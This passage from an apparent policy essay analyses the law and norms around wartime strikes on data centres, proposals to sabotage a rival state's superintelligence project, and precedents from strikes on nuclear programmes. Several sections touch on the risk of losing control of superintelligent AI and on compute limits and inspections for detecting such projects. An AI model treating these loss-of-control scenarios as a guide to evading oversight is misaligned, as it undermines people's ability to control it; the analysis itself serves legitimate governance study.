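In the mitk.am article, Kubo Mačák, a specialist in the law of armed conflict, explains that an attacker may treat a data centre as a military objective only if the site makes an effective contribution to military action and destroying it would bring a definite military advantage. The wording comes from a 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions, to which Russia and Ukraine are parties but the United States, Israel and Iran are not. Most lawyers think the same test binds every state as customary law. Mačák thinks a data centre might qualify if the attacker knows that it holds military intelligence or runs AI tools for the armed forces.

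Ioannis Kalpouzos, a legal scholar quoted by The Intercept (2026), thinks that a data centre used solely or primarily for military purposes is a lawful target, and that this includes one supporting the Pentagon's cloud contract. His view supports Iran's case only if the buildings it hit were doing such work. The companies say little about where their military sites are, partly because an enemy would want to attack those sites. But an enemy can also use this secrecy as an excuse to suspect every other building the companies own. The protocol partly addresses this problem by requiring attackers to presume, when in doubt, that an object normally used for civilian purposes is not contributing to military action.

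Many data centres serve soldiers and civilians at once. Andrew Reddie of the University of California, Berkeley, told CNN that they "don't carry a sticker that says, 'Military data here!'" The law has no intermediate category for such buildings. If a site's military use meets the legal test, the site is a military objective, even if most of its customers are civilians.

The attacker must then consider proportionality, which forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians and their property would be excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage. Deaths in a hospital that has lost its patient records would count for a great deal if the attacker could have foreseen them, while a missed taxi would count for little or nothing. Lawyers disagree about whether data is property, so it is unclear how to treat the files that Yandex's customers lost.

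These rules leave room for disagreement about whether a given attack is lawful. Joseph Jarnecki, a researcher at RUSI, said in comments relayed by mitk.am that Ukraine's strikes on Yandex probably violated the law, and he worried about the risk to a world that increasingly depends on digital services. Ukraine could reply that Yandex's services helped the Russian army, but it would need evidence about the sites it hit. Its complaint that Russia attacked first would not justify the strikes, because the protocol forbids reprisals against civilian objects. *Data Centers as Military Objectives* (Milanovic and Schmitt, 2026) examines both governments' justifications under this branch of law.

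Rezaei's threat against economic targets would be difficult to defend under the usual reading of the law, which does not count earning money for an enemy as contributing to military action. Unlike most states, the United States accepts attacks on economic activity that sustains an enemy's war effort, so its lawyers would find it harder than others would to reject the same argument from Iran.

The site struck at Balakovo is close to the nuclear power station that supplies its electricity. The protocol prohibits attacks on military objectives near a nuclear power station if they might release radiation and cause severe civilian losses. Nobody reported damage to the power station. But AI developers want large and steady supplies of electricity, so they may build more of their data centres beside reactors, where bombing them would be dangerous even if they were lawful targets.

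Defenders must also, as far as feasible, keep military objectives away from densely populated areas and protect civilians under their control from the effects of attacks. *Data Centers at War* (Klonowska and Schmitt, 2026) stresses that peacetime decisions about where to put data centres and how to protect them may determine the risks to civilians in war. The International Committee of the Red Cross has urged states to separate military from civilian digital infrastructure where they can. A government that runs its army's software on the same servers as its hospitals' software saves money but makes those servers a possible target.

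Hendrycks and Khoja's advice to build data centres far from cities fits the defender's duty well. If B instead placed hospital systems beside military AI work to embarrass an attacker, it would neglect that duty. But A would still have to count the patients when judging proportionality, so the tactic might work.

### Did the attackers behave as if they were breaking a norm?

Leaders who expect disgrace usually hide what they have done, as Nixon did when he bombed Cambodia. Iran and Russia announced their attacks and repeated them, and Ukraine presented its own as a response. This suggests none of them expected to suffer much for destroying a data centre.

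The explanations Iran and Russia gave are more informative. Finnemore and Sikkink treat excuses as evidence that a norm exists, and both countries insisted that their targets were serving enemy forces. They could believably have said that they were wrecking the enemy's economy, since both also attacked other parts of it. They seem to have recognised a rule that civilian data centres are off limits unless they help the enemy fight. But this is the ordinary rule for any building in a war, so it gives no special protection to data centres or AI facilities.

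The rule may also restrain very little, since an attacker can cite it without applying it. *جنگ بر سر قدرت پردازش*, from the Iranian news agency Mehr News, accepts that data centres' military importance does not make all of them lawful targets. It lists the relevant tests, including proportionality and precautions, and then declares Iran's attacks justified because the sites supported American operations. Russia's statements are similarly brief. If a sentence about intelligence processing is enough to excuse an attack on almost any modern data centre, the norm mainly affects governments' public statements.

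Other governments' reactions would be better evidence of a norm, because a norm's strength depends on whether they object to violations. The Associated Press's account of the October strikes quotes experts and frustrated customers, but it mentions no foreign government condemning the attacks on data centres. It does mention that President Trump blamed Ukraine's attacks on refineries for raising oil prices, but that complaint was about economic interests rather than proper conduct. A single article is weak evidence, and governments may have protested elsewhere.

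Retaliation in kind followed in both wars. Retaliation can help to maintain a norm if it makes clear that an act was unacceptable and stops when the other side stops. The official who said that two could play seems to have been warning of consequences more than calling the act unacceptable. If Ukraine hoped to restore restraint, it had not succeeded by 2 December, when Russia hit Dnipro. Each side appears to have concluded that data centres were fair targets, and perhaps good ones. Doug Madory, an internet analyst at the security company Infoblox, told Stokel-Walker that he expected 2026 to be the first year in which drone strikes destroying data centres became common.

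The 2026 attacks are evidence against a strong existing norm against physically attacking data centres. However, they took place in wars in which the belligerents bombed data centres along with power stations, ports, refineries and warehouses. Bombing refineries in wartime doesn't establish that states may bomb one another's refineries in peacetime, and the restraint that normally protects refineries has survived many wars. Peacetime restraint towards data centres could survive in the same way.

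The attacks have nevertheless removed one possible source of restraint. Schelling thought that an unbroken record of non-use made nuclear weapons harder to use, and Iran's strikes in March ended any such record for commercial data centres. A president whose advisers propose bombing a data centre can no longer object that it is unprecedented, only that nobody has done it to a country with which they were at peace.

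### From wartime targets to peacetime sabotage

A could not easily use the reasons that Iran and Russia gave. If it bombed B's laboratory in peacetime, the bombing itself could start an armed conflict, and the rules on targets would then apply. B's researchers would not be contributing to military action, because there would be none. A's lawyers might point out that the protocol also covers objects intended for future military use, but they would still have to show that destroying the laboratory offered a definite advantage in the circumstances of the time. A forecast that the laboratory's AI might one day make B dominant would probably be too speculative, and A would also have to justify using force at all.

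A war over something else would remove much of this difficulty. If A and B were already fighting over territory, and B's army was using the laboratory's models to choose targets, A could attack the laboratory's data centre for a reason that many lawyers would accept. A's main aim might be to stop a superintelligence bid, but nobody outside its government could be sure. Ukraine's strikes on Yandex left the same uncertainty about motive. A norm against preventive strikes would therefore offer AI projects little protection once a war began, and companies that take defence contracts would give up some of the protection that remained.

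Peacetime attacks on data centres have so far only been discussed. In August 2026 the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, published Jacob Stokes's *Superpowers and AGI*, which considers how AGI would affect competition between the United States and China. The report does not judge whether or when AGI will arrive. The options it discusses for the United States include cyber sabotage of Chinese data centres and strikes on them.

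At an online event the following week, Stokes said that American agencies, including the Department of Defense and the National Security Agency, should begin to assess what intelligence they would need to justify such actions. He compared this to an earlier period, when policymakers learned how nuclear weapons worked and based policy on that science. He was recommending that agencies prepare, not that a president take such actions, but preparation would make a later threat more believable.

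This openness contrasts with the secrecy of planning under the nuclear taboo. In 1968 officials in Washington shut down General Westmoreland's secret study of nuclear options at Khe Sanh because they feared it would leak. Stokes made his suggestion in public and under his own name, the day after CNAS (2026) featured the report in a collection of its experts' work on Chinese AI. If planning an attack on a rival's data centres were already shameful, a think tank that hopes to influence officials would probably have been more discreet.

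The comparison is uneven, because analysts have always had more freedom than generals. Strategists at RAND discussed nuclear war openly while the taboo against it was growing, so a published proposal to attack data centres does not rule out a stigma against doing so. A government disowning the idea, or an official losing influence for supporting it, would be stronger evidence of a stigma. Chinese protests would be weaker evidence, because China would object to a plan to attack its own data centres even if it saw nothing wrong with attacking American ones. Its objection would begin to suggest a norm only if it also renounced such attacks. Criticism from Americans who thought the attack would succeed but still considered it wrong would count for more, since they would be condemning something that might benefit them.

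Stokes's wording suggests a weaker form of restraint. He asked what intelligence would justify an attack, which assumes that a government needs a justification and that suspicion alone would not provide one. This position is weaker than a taboo, under which the question would hardly arise, but stronger than having no norm, in which case only the attack's chance of success would matter. It therefore leaves open a peacetime counterpart to what Iran and Russia did in war, where a claim about what was happening inside a building was enough to excuse destroying it. American agencies would have to make that claim about a superintelligence bid, which is much harder to observe than an army's internet traffic, and they could not publish their best evidence without showing China how they had obtained it.

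## The case for a norm against superintelligence bids, and the threats it would justify

Governments would take an accusation that a rival is making a superintelligence bid more seriously if they already agreed that such bids were wrong. This is one reason to cultivate a norm against bids first. Another is that bids create the danger of attack. If a state never tries to build superintelligence, its rivals have no bid to sabotage. A norm against strikes, by contrast, would leave in place both the race and the fear that makes governments consider striking. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum count preventive war among the catastrophic risks of racing. They think it especially plausible when a state cannot credibly promise not to use AGI to dominate other states.

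A bid also endangers countries that have no part in the rivalry. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) propose a treaty that would halt progress towards superintelligence, possibly for decades. They argue that anyone who built it, anywhere, would threaten everyone, and that even a 10 per cent chance of human extinction should prompt governments to act. They point out that the nuclear industry takes strict precautions against accidents that are hundreds of times less likely and would kill millions of times fewer people.

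What the norm covers depends on why people condemn B. B's rivals will object to an attempt to dominate, but its allies may not. Even its allies have reason to object if B might lose control of what it builds, as Hendrycks and Khoja observe, but that objection also applies to A's project. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) proposes a wider norm in its draft preamble, under which nobody should create superintelligence until the international community is confident of controlling it and has the necessary governance in place. That would rule out even a joint American and Chinese project before those conditions were met.

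*Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025) finds a legal basis for this wider norm in the human right to life. States can sometimes justify causing deaths that are proportionate to a legitimate aim, but the paper concludes that no aim, including medical research and national defence, could justify AI development that ended in human extinction. However, governments have to judge a project before they know how it ends, so they would need to agree on how large a chance of extinction makes it wrongful. A breach of human rights law also does not by itself entitle another state to attack.

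### Is a bid an act of war?

Hendrycks and Khoja go further and argue that pursuing dominance through superintelligence can count as an act of war. Rehman and colleagues at RAND had called threats of sabotage "unilateral and coercive", and Hendrycks and Khoja reply that those words describe the bid instead. In their view, a state that threatens to sabotage a bid is defending itself and trying to preserve some balance of power. They call the threat proportionate because the bidder seeks complete power and might escape the nuclear deterrence that now restrains it.

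RAND accurately describes the threat as unilateral and coercive, since A would decide on its own to make it and would do so to change B's behaviour. But this does not show that the threat is wrong, because a householder who threatens an armed burglar also acts unilaterally and coercively.

The description fits the bid less well. B's decision is unilateral, since it exposes other countries to danger without their consent. But coercion involves a demand, and B demands nothing by training a model. It could coerce others later if the model worked and B's leaders chose to use it that way. Calling the bid an act of war therefore depends on predicting both B's success and its intentions. The phrase fits even less well if the fear is that B will lose control, because B would then be recklessly endangering itself.

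Hendrycks and Khoja concede that few people yet see building superintelligence as a grave escalation. They expect norms to become "more accepting of efforts to disrupt it in the name of self-preservation", and point out that mutual assured destruction would have sounded absurd to many people in 1930. Attitudes can change that much, but in the nuclear case people came to tolerate threats of retaliation while turning against first use, which most Americans had supported in 1945. Hendrycks and Khoja need people to become more accepting of the state that attacks first.

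### From a wrong to a threat

If governments came to regard a superintelligence bid as wrong, A's foreign minister could answer criticism of an attack on B's cooling system by pointing to B's bid instead of defending her own government. Allies who would once have condemned A might only appeal for calm, and third countries might refuse to join B's sanctions. A could then carry out its threat with less political backlash, which would make the threat more credible.

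But people can condemn an act without allowing just anyone to punish it. Most societies condemn theft but forbid the victim to burn down the thief's house. Many governments condemn land mines, yet none claims a right to bomb the factories that make them. A norm against superintelligence bids might lead to sanctions and export bans without making sabotage any more acceptable. The norm would justify A's threat only if governments also accepted that a state in A's position may use force to uphold it.

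### Restraint without a threat

The norm could also stop B directly, because a bid needs the cooperation of a small number of people. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff. They also cite the head of an Amazon research laboratory, who said he would trust fewer than 150 people to develop a frontier model with a huge computing budget. Most researchers want to obey the law and stay employed, so Scher and colleagues expect that making dangerous research socially unacceptable would have a considerable effect. They point to the 1975 meeting at Asilomar in California, where biologists agreed to guidelines that prohibited some experiments with recombinant DNA. They also propose offering asylum to whistleblowers, since people working on a secret project may fear it themselves.

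In the model used earlier, such resistance would raise C, the cost of a bid. With the starting values, B holds back only if it thinks A is at least 78 per cent likely to act on a detected bid. If C doubled from 20 to 40, that threshold would fall to 47 per cent. If C reached 70, B would have nothing to gain from a bid even if A never acted. A norm that made engineers resign could therefore replace part of the threat.

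*The Manhattan Trap* (2025) argues that leaders who understood the danger would seldom need to be deterred. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum illustrate the usual case for racing by assigning a state a value of 4 if it races alone, 3 if neither side races, 2 if both race and 0 if it alone holds back. With these values, each state does better by racing whatever the other does. *The Manhattan Trap* instead treats the race as a trust dilemma, in which each state would rather hold back as long as it can trust the other to do so.

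Fear of losing control could turn the first situation into the second by making victory less attractive. If racing alone were worth only 2.5 and nothing else changed, B would do best to hold back once it thought A at least 80 per cent likely to do the same. If leaders feared that any race would probably end in disaster, and valued racing at 0.5 whether they raced alone or together, a 17 per cent chance that the other side would hold back would be enough. The paper claims that even limited trust would suffice. These figures are only illustrative, but they show that the claim assumes leaders see superintelligence as a danger to the country that builds it. In 2025, Scher and colleagues judged that neither the American nor the Chinese government was worried enough to agree to a halt.

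### Self-defence under the UN Charter

Even a widely shared norm would not make A's attack lawful. A would still have to explain how B's research amounted to an armed attack, which Article 51 of the UN Charter requires for self-defense.

Lawyers have already extended the term to some computer operations. The Tallinn Manual is a 2013 expert study of how international law applies to cyber operations. According to *A Case Study of the 2016 Korean Cyber Command Compromise* (2017), the experts all agreed that a cyber operation could be grave enough to count as an armed attack, and most thought this was possible even without a weapon in the ordinary sense. They judged an operation by its scale and effects, a test they took from the International Court of Justice's 1986 judgment in Nicaragua v. United States.

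A training run fails this test however large it is, because it has not yet done anything to A. But if A's sabotage damaged B's data centre as seriously as a bombing would, it would pass the test as an armed attack, and B could invoke the right that A had claimed. A could avoid this by keeping the damage small, but then the sabotage would be less likely to stop the bid.

A's lawyers might argue instead that an armed attack was coming. *Internet Attacks*, an early paper on rules for cyber conflict, notes that scholars disagree about whether Article 51 includes an older customary right to strike first. The classic account of that right comes from a dispute over the *Caroline*, an American steamer that British forces destroyed in New York State in 1837. Daniel Webster, the American secretary of state, insisted that the need for self-defence must be "instant, overwhelming" and leave no time for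 deliberation. A forecast that B may have superintelligence next year falls far short of that standard.

Some lawyers now consider an attack imminent if the victim has reached its last opportunity to prevent it, even if the attack is not hours or days away. This interpretation suits A better, because an intelligence recursion might be its last chance to stop B. But there must still be an attack to prevent, and B's leaders may not have decided on one. A would have a much stronger case if B's leaders had announced that they would use superintelligence to disarm their rivals.

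If A mainly fears an accident, self-defence is the wrong argument, because an accident is not an armed attack. A might instead plead necessity, which can excuse a breach of international law committed to avert a grave and imminent peril. Lawyers generally do not accept necessity as an excuse for aggression, so the plea would help more if A had corrupted a training file than if A had fired a missile. The risk of an accident therefore gives A little legal support for an attack, even though it is the reason for a norm against bids that has the widest appeal.

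### Enforcement by one state or under an agreement

Some advocates of a moratorium would also use force, but to uphold an agreement. In a 2023 magazine article, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of MIRI, called for an international moratorium on frontier AI development. He wrote that if a country outside the agreement was building a large cluster of AI chips, the signatories should fear a violation of the moratorium more than a war. He said they should "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike", a line MIRI later quoted in its critique of MAIM.

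This sounds harsher than MAIM, whose escalation ladder begins with covert interference, but it is more even-handed in that the signatories would have stopped their own frontier projects before attacking anyone else's. They would also be responding to a collection of chips, which intelligence agencies have some hope of finding, and would not need to judge a rival's ambitions.

Scher and colleagues write such enforcement into their draft treaty. It would prohibit training runs that use more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations and require approval and monitoring for those above 10²². The upper limit is strict, since training DeepSeek's R1 model took about four times that many operations. If credible evidence showed that any state, member or not, was breaking the rules to develop superintelligence, or was about to, a member could take what the draft calls "Protective Actions". These include cyber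 sabotage, the seizure of chips and military attacks on AI hardware. Scher and colleagues cite past attacks on Iraqi and Iranian weapons programmes as precedents.

The draft limits these actions more tightly than MAIM does. They must be necessary, proportionate and a last resort, which normally means first trying measures such as sanctions or an appeal to the UN Security Council. The attacker must publish its purpose, its targets and the conditions under which it will stop. Other members promise not to retaliate. These terms would strengthen A's assurance as well as its threat, because B would know what to stop doing and A would have publicly committed to stop in return.

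The legal case for enforcement is weakest against states outside the agreement, which are the ones Yudkowsky had in mind. A member would have accepted in advance that others might attack its illegal projects, though lawyers could dispute whether that consent was valid. A non-member would not have consented, and other countries cannot sign away its rights under the UN Charter. The draft bases its claim to pre-emptive self-defence on Article 51 and on the scale and speed of the danger, but a country that had refused to join would probably reject that reasoning too. A member could withdraw after a year's notice, during which it would have to give up or disable its large chip clusters, but it would still be open to attack afterwards.

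The draft also does not fully replace unilateral judgement. A single member could attack first and face a review afterwards, and in an emergency it could skip the milder measures. An Executive Council, initially made up of the United States and China, would conduct the review and could call for sanctions if it found the attack unjustified. The council needs consensus to order an inspection or amend the agreement. If it also needed consensus to condemn an attack, either country could block a ruling against itself. The draft gives an accused state 36 hours to acknowledge a complaint and five days to answer it, which is meant to encourage others to wait for a ruling before they act. Scher and colleagues admit that no agreement can stop a state from doing what it thinks its security requires.

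Barnett and Scher rate the risk of war as low under an internationally agreed halt and high when states merely threaten one another with sabotage. They favour a halt, and their ratings partly assume that it succeeds. A halt would seldom need enforcing if almost every country accepted it, but if China refused, enforcement could cause the war that the halt was meant to prevent.

### Telling a bid from ordinary research

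With or without an agreement, somebody has to decide whether a bid is under way. AI companies complicate this by talking openly about plans that resemble one. In September 2025, Hendrycks and Khoja quoted Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, as writing that because AI systems can help make smarter ones, "a temporary lead could be parlayed into a durable advantage". Sam Altman of OpenAI had considered how progress would change if AI did a decade's research in a year or a month. If planning to automate AI research is a bid, several leading companies were already making one. Governments would then be trying to stigmatise ambitions that are ordinary in the industry, which is harder than stigmatising something almost nobody considers doing.

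Hendrycks and Khoja draw the line at the recursion itself. This permits most current work but makes it harder to tell when the line has been crossed, because satellites cannot show who approves a training run. B could let its AI systems do everything except approve the final run, and truthfully report that a human was in charge.

B might also be automating safety research. OpenAI once had a team whose goal was to automate alignment research, which tries to make AI systems act as people intend. Scher and colleagues describe the same goal as a key focus of a team at Anthropic. An AI system that could do this work could probably also do much of the work of building a more capable model. A's intelligence agencies could therefore report the project as a bid for superintelligence even if B's leaders sincerely regarded it as a precaution.

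Inspecting the models would not remove the uncertainty. MIRI points out that developers cannot reliably predict what their next model will be able to do. They can also make a finished model considerably more capable through further training or by connecting it to software that helps it act independently. A model that passed an inspection in spring might be able to automate research by autumn without another large training run.

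Limits on computation avoid arguments about intentions, but they go out of date. Scher and colleagues report that the computation needed for a given level of capability has been falling about threefold each year. At that rate, a result that takes 10²⁴ operations today would take fewer than 10²² in a little over four years, and B could achieve it without asking for approval. The draft therefore allows a technical body to change the limits and bans research into more efficient methods. These provisions would make the rule last longer, but also make it much broader than a norm against bids for dominance. A few researchers with ordinary computers might break it, and A could hardly present an attack on them as self-defence.

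### The accuser as judge

A may sincerely believe that B is making a bid, but it would also benefit from sabotaging B's project. Sabotage would delay B and cost it money even if the project was an ordinary commercial one. A therefore has a motive to accuse B whether or not the accusation is true, and other governments should give the accusation little weight without independent evidence. The TIME essay on MAIM gives them some grounds for suspicion, since it lists maintaining "strategic advantage" and restricting rivals' ambitions among the strategy's purposes.

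Secret sabotage makes the problem worse. It may still deter B, as Hendrycks and Khoja argue, but A cannot use a norm against bids to justify an attack it doesn't admit to. If B's cooling system failed for no apparent reason, other governments would not learn that B had done something unacceptable, or perhaps even that B had been attacked. Admitting to the attack and explaining the reason for it could expose A's intelligence sources and provoke retaliation.

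The public statement that Scher and colleagues require would at least give other governments a claim to examine. Their draft also forbids members to use enforcement as a pretext for seizing territory, changing a regime, extracting resources or pursuing wider military aims. Members are more likely to abuse enforcement to hold back a competitor. The draft rules this out in general terms, because it permits attacks only to prevent superintelligence. But a reviewer could learn little about the attacker's motive from the physical evidence, because an attacker would destroy the same chips whether it feared superintelligence or wanted to protect its own companies' market.

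### Racing states as enforcers

Even if B really is making a bid, A is poorly placed to object if A is making one too. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum collect examples of American enthusiasm for a race. In 2024 a congressional commission advised Congress to set up a programme like the Manhattan Project to acquire AGI. The government's 2025 AI Action Plan has "Winning the Race" in its title and calls victory imperative. Neither document explicitly mentions a bid for superintelligence, but that would give Chinese officials little reassurance.

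Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also observe that a racing state has two priorities, to avoid slowing itself down and to slow its competitors. A would therefore want to sabotage B even if it cared nothing for the norm. Other governments could not tell from the attack alone whether A was enforcing a rule or trying to win.

A could reply that self-defence does not require innocence, since even a thief may defend his life against another thief. This is fair, but A would then have to show that an armed attack was under way or imminent. If A claims instead to be enforcing a norm, it does not have to show an armed attack, but it does have to explain why the norm does not apply to its own project. Hendrycks and Khoja's case for sabotage draws on both self-defence and norm enforcement, and a racing state would have trouble with either.

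The difficulty is greatest if the norm rests on the danger of losing control, because A would have to convince B's allies that its project was much safer than B's without revealing how its own project worked. If the norm rests on fear of domination, A would have to persuade them that its lead threatened nobody.

MIRI describes MAIM as a regime in which states limit their own AI development while using threats to make rivals do the same. A state that limited its own development would have a much better claim to enforce the norm. But MAIM is part of a wider strategy that also includes competitiveness, which Mazarr summarises as ensuring that others do not reach superintelligence first. If Washington pursued that goal, it would struggle to convince Beijing that it was upholding a rule against racing.

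Countries outside the race have better standing to enforce the norm, but few of them could disable an American or Chinese project. The Netherlands could do more than most by refusing to sell the machines that make advanced chips. Otherwise, the governments most able to enforce the norm would have to restrain themselves first. Scher and colleagues accept that their proposed agreement would give up the American lead in AI, and say the political will for it does not yet exist.

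## What strikes on nuclear programmes did to both norms

Some strategists want a norm against bids for superintelligence like the one that already exists against acquiring nuclear weapons. Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), in force since 1970, almost every country has promised not to acquire them, although the treaty recognises five countries that already had them. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspects civilian nuclear sites to check that no material is diverted to weapons, a system known as safeguards. A weaker norm protects nuclear sites from attack. The 1977 Geneva protocol places special limits on attacking nuclear power stations, but these do not cover research reactors or enrichment plants. Israel and the United States have bombed such sites in Iraq, Syria and Iran. These strikes are the closest historical evidence of what happens when a state breaks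 the norm against attacking nuclear sites in order to stop a rival from breaking the norm against acquiring nuclear weapons.

### Israel's raid on Osirak

Israel tried milder measures before it bombed Iraq, much as MAIM's escalation ladder recommends. According to Reiter's *Preventive Attacks Against Nuclear Programs and the “Success” at Osiraq*, Israel filed a false laser patent in the late 1970s to mislead Arab researchers. In April 1979 its agents damaged two reactor cores meant for Iraq by setting off explosions at a French plant, and they may also have murdered three engineers who worked for the Iraqi programme. The project went ahead, and on 7 June 1981 eight Israeli F-16s destroyed the larger of two French-supplied reactors at Osirak, near Baghdad, before it had started operating. The raid killed ten Iraqi soldiers and a French civilian, according to Fuhrmann's *Preventive War and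 the Spread of Nuclear Programs*.

Israel called the raid self-defence. The Israel Foreign Ministry (1981) said Iraq threatened Israel's existence and had declared itself at war with Israel since 1948. At the UN Security Council, Ireland's delegate found it "deeply worrying" that Israel also claimed a right to do the same in future.

The UN Security Council unanimously rejected Israel's argument in *Resolution 487* (1981). It condemned the raid as a clear violation of the UN Charter and "the norms of international conduct", and called on Israel to refrain from further attacks or threats of them. It noted that Iraq had accepted safeguards, which the IAEA said had worked satisfactorily, while Israel had never joined the NPT. The Council called the raid a serious threat to the whole safeguards regime, said Iraq was entitled to redress, and urged Israel to open its own nuclear facilities to inspection.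 A state that sabotaged a rival's AI project while running its own could expect a similar demand.

The penalties were mild. The Council imposed no sanctions, although Shafaq News' *Israeli Attack on Iraq's Osirak 1981* recounts that the IAEA's member states suspended technical assistance to Israel. The United States held back some F-16s due for delivery and voted for the resolution, partly to calm Arab governments that suspected it of complicity. In July an American intelligence assessment, quoted in the Wilson Center's *A Lesson from the 1981 Raid on Osirak*, concluded that the raid had hurt American interests in the region, so Washington had selfish reasons to condemn its ally. In a memorandum held by the University of Maryland Digital Archive, the national security adviser, Richard Allen, told President Reagan that he did not have to decide whether Israel had broken American law, and that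 the raid was a political question rather than a legal one.

### Did the raid slow Iraq's weapons effort?

Defenders of the raid point out that Iraq had no nuclear weapon when it fought the United States in 1991. Reiter considers Jeremy Tamsett's version of this argument the best. Tamsett argued that losing the reactor forced Iraq to stop pursuing plutonium and try to enrich uranium instead, which raised technical problems it could not solve in time.

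Reiter replies that the reactor would not have given Iraq a bomb either, because it was poorly suited to making plutonium. The CIA thought it could produce about 1 kilogram a year, the Iraqis 2, the French 4 and the Israelis 8. Even the most sophisticated bomb design needs 5 kilograms, so Iraq would have needed between about eight months and five years to make enough. French technicians were always on site, and diverting enough plutonium for one bomb would have taken some 1,200 movements of radioactive rods. Reiter expects that France would have noticed and cut off the fuel. Daragahi (2021), in *Israel’s 1981 bombing of Iraq nuclear reactor*, adds that France had secret plans to keep Iraq from getting the bomb.

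After the Osirak raid, Saddam Hussein released a leading physicist, Jafar Dhia Jafar, from prison and told him to help build a weapon in secret. By Reiter's figures, the programme grew from 400 scientists and $400 million to 7,000 scientists and $10 billion. Jafar persuaded Saddam that it was better to "stay inside" the NPT and "learn how to deceive" the inspectors, who could confirm that Osirak was in ruins while the real work continued elsewhere.

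Braut-Hegghammer (2011), in *Revisiting Osirak*, draws on new Iraqi sources and accepts part of each account. She finds that the raid forced Iraq onto a slower, harder technical route, but also triggered a covert weapons programme that had not existed before. Within a decade, Iraq was close to being able to build a bomb. Reiter reports that Saddam had already ordered his scientists to build a weapon in 1979, but both think Iraq tried harder after the raid.

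In the terms of the earlier model, the raid stopped one attempt but made the next harder to detect, because Iraq replaced a project that foreigners could watch with a secret one. The delay still had some value, because Iraq's defeat in 1991 exposed it to much more intrusive inspections before it had a weapon. But Israel could not have counted on that in 1981, and a state that sabotages an AI project could not count on similar luck.

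### The quiet strike on Syria

In 2007 Israel discovered that Syria was secretly building a reactor at al-Kibar with North Korean help. Prime Minister Ehud Olmert asked President George W. Bush to bomb it. Bush thought the mission would be easy but refused. In his memoirs, which Fuhrmann quotes, he explained that an attack "with no warning or announced justification would create severe blowback". Israel bombed the reactor that September.

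Bush's fears proved exaggerated, at least for Israel. Few leaders condemned the strike, and some observers concluded that other governments secretly welcomed it. Syria bulldozed the ruins, apparently to stop the IAEA from learning more about them. Syria would have struggled to demand redress, as Iraq had, without explaining why it had built a secret reactor.

Israel also made the 2007 strike easy to ignore. It did not publicly acknowledge the attack until 2018, so it never asked other governments to accept a right to carry out such attacks. They could avoid the subject, which they could not do after Israel's open claim in 1981. This would encourage a state that hoped to sabotage an AI project in secret. But the silence also did little to strengthen the norm against acquisition, because Israel did not publicly accuse Syria of breaking a rule. The IAEA's board reported Syria to the Security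 Council only in 2011.

### Iran in 2025 and 2026

Iran was a harder target because it had several important sites, including an enrichment plant inside a mountain at Fordow. Israel began bombing on 13 June 2025, hours after the IAEA found Iran in breach of its obligations, according to CSIS's *Damage to Iran's Nuclear Program*. The United States joined on 22 June. Seven stealth bombers dropped fourteen 30,000-pound bombs on Fordow and Natanz, and a submarine fired cruise missiles at Isfahan (Carnegie Endowment, 2025).

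The United States and Israel both said that Iran was close to producing nuclear weapons, which Iran denied, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *US, Israel attack Iranian nuclear targets*. In a letter to the Security Council, the United States described its attack as collective self-defence with Israel. Although Iran had recently been found in breach of its obligations, the United States did not claim that the NPT entitled it to attack, and nothing in the treaty would have supported that claim.

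Western governments were much more sympathetic to Israel than they had been in 1981. After its first strikes, G7 leaders affirmed Israel's right to defend itself and said Iran must never have a nuclear weapon. Russia and China condemned the attacks. The Security Council passed no resolution like the one on Osirak, and the United States could have vetoed one.

Assessments of the damage differed widely. The American Defense Intelligence Agency initially estimated that the strikes had set the programme back "maybe a few months", according to the Arms Control Association's *Israel and U.S. Strike Iran’s Nuclear Program*. Tulsi Gabbard, the director of national intelligence, said that Iran would need years to rebuild the three sites, and President Trump said the strikes had "obliterated" the programme. Albright and Faragasso, in *Post-Attack Assessment of the First 12 Days of Israeli and U.S.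 Strikes*, concluded from satellite images that the strikes had set Iran back significantly.

These estimates partly measure different things. Iran might need years to rebuild an enrichment plant, but much less time to make a bomb at a small hidden site if its enriched uranium survived. The Carnegie Endowment similarly distinguishes damage to infrastructure from the loss of the ability to build a weapon.

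The United States and Israel attacked Iran again on 28 February 2026, two days after American and Iranian negotiators met in Geneva. Rafael Grossi, the IAEA's director general, had advised both sides there on how to verify Iran's programme, CFJC Today reports in *UN nuclear watchdog says it’s unable to verify whether Iran has suspended*. Trump said one of the main reasons for the new campaign was to prevent Iran from getting a nuclear weapon.

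The campaign was much broader than the 2025 strikes and led to the first attacks on data centres in the Gulf. In its first days it seems to have done little further harm to the nuclear programme. The IAEA confirmed damage to entrance buildings at Natanz. AFP's *UN watchdog says no damage to Iran sites housing nuclear material* (2026) reports that the agency saw no damage to facilities containing nuclear material.

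In October, Grossi told the Security Council that the IAEA had seen no repair or reconstruction at any of the damaged sites since June 2025, according to Fakti's *IAEA: Iran not restoring destroyed nuclear sites*. This supports the view that the strikes did lasting damage. But the agency could not say where Iran's uranium was or what condition it was in. Its latest estimate was 440.9 kilograms enriched to 60 per cent, not far below the roughly 90 per cent needed for weapons.

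After the 2025 strikes, IAEA inspectors regained access only to undamaged sites, according to VOV World's *IAEA resumes inspection of Iran's nuclear facilities*. Press TV's *Routine nuclear inspections ‘impossible’ amid aggression* (2026) reports that in September 2026 Iran told the agency it was "irrational" to expect routine inspections under continuing attack. By November, the IAEA had been unable to track the uranium at the bombed sites for about 18 months. Mehr News reports that Iran refused even to discuss new inspections while Trump was threatening further strikes on its nuclear facilities.

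Iran may be using the threats as an excuse to hide its uranium. But it also has a genuine reason to keep inspectors out, because an attacker would need to know where the uranium was to bomb it.

| Strike | Attacker's public justification | Other governments' response | Effect on the programme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iraq, 1981 | Self-defence against a future nuclear attack | Unanimous condemnation, mild penalties | Lost the reactor, then pursued a bomb in secret |
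| Syria, 2007 | None at the time | Little condemnation | Lost an unfinished reactor |
| Iran, 2025 | Self-defence against a weapon said to be close | G7 support for Israel, condemnation by Russia and China | Severe damage, but no agreement on the length of the delay |
| Iran, 2026 | Preventing a nuclear weapon, among other aims | Western pressure on Iran, opposed by Russia and China | Little further nuclear damage in the first days, no return to normal inspections |

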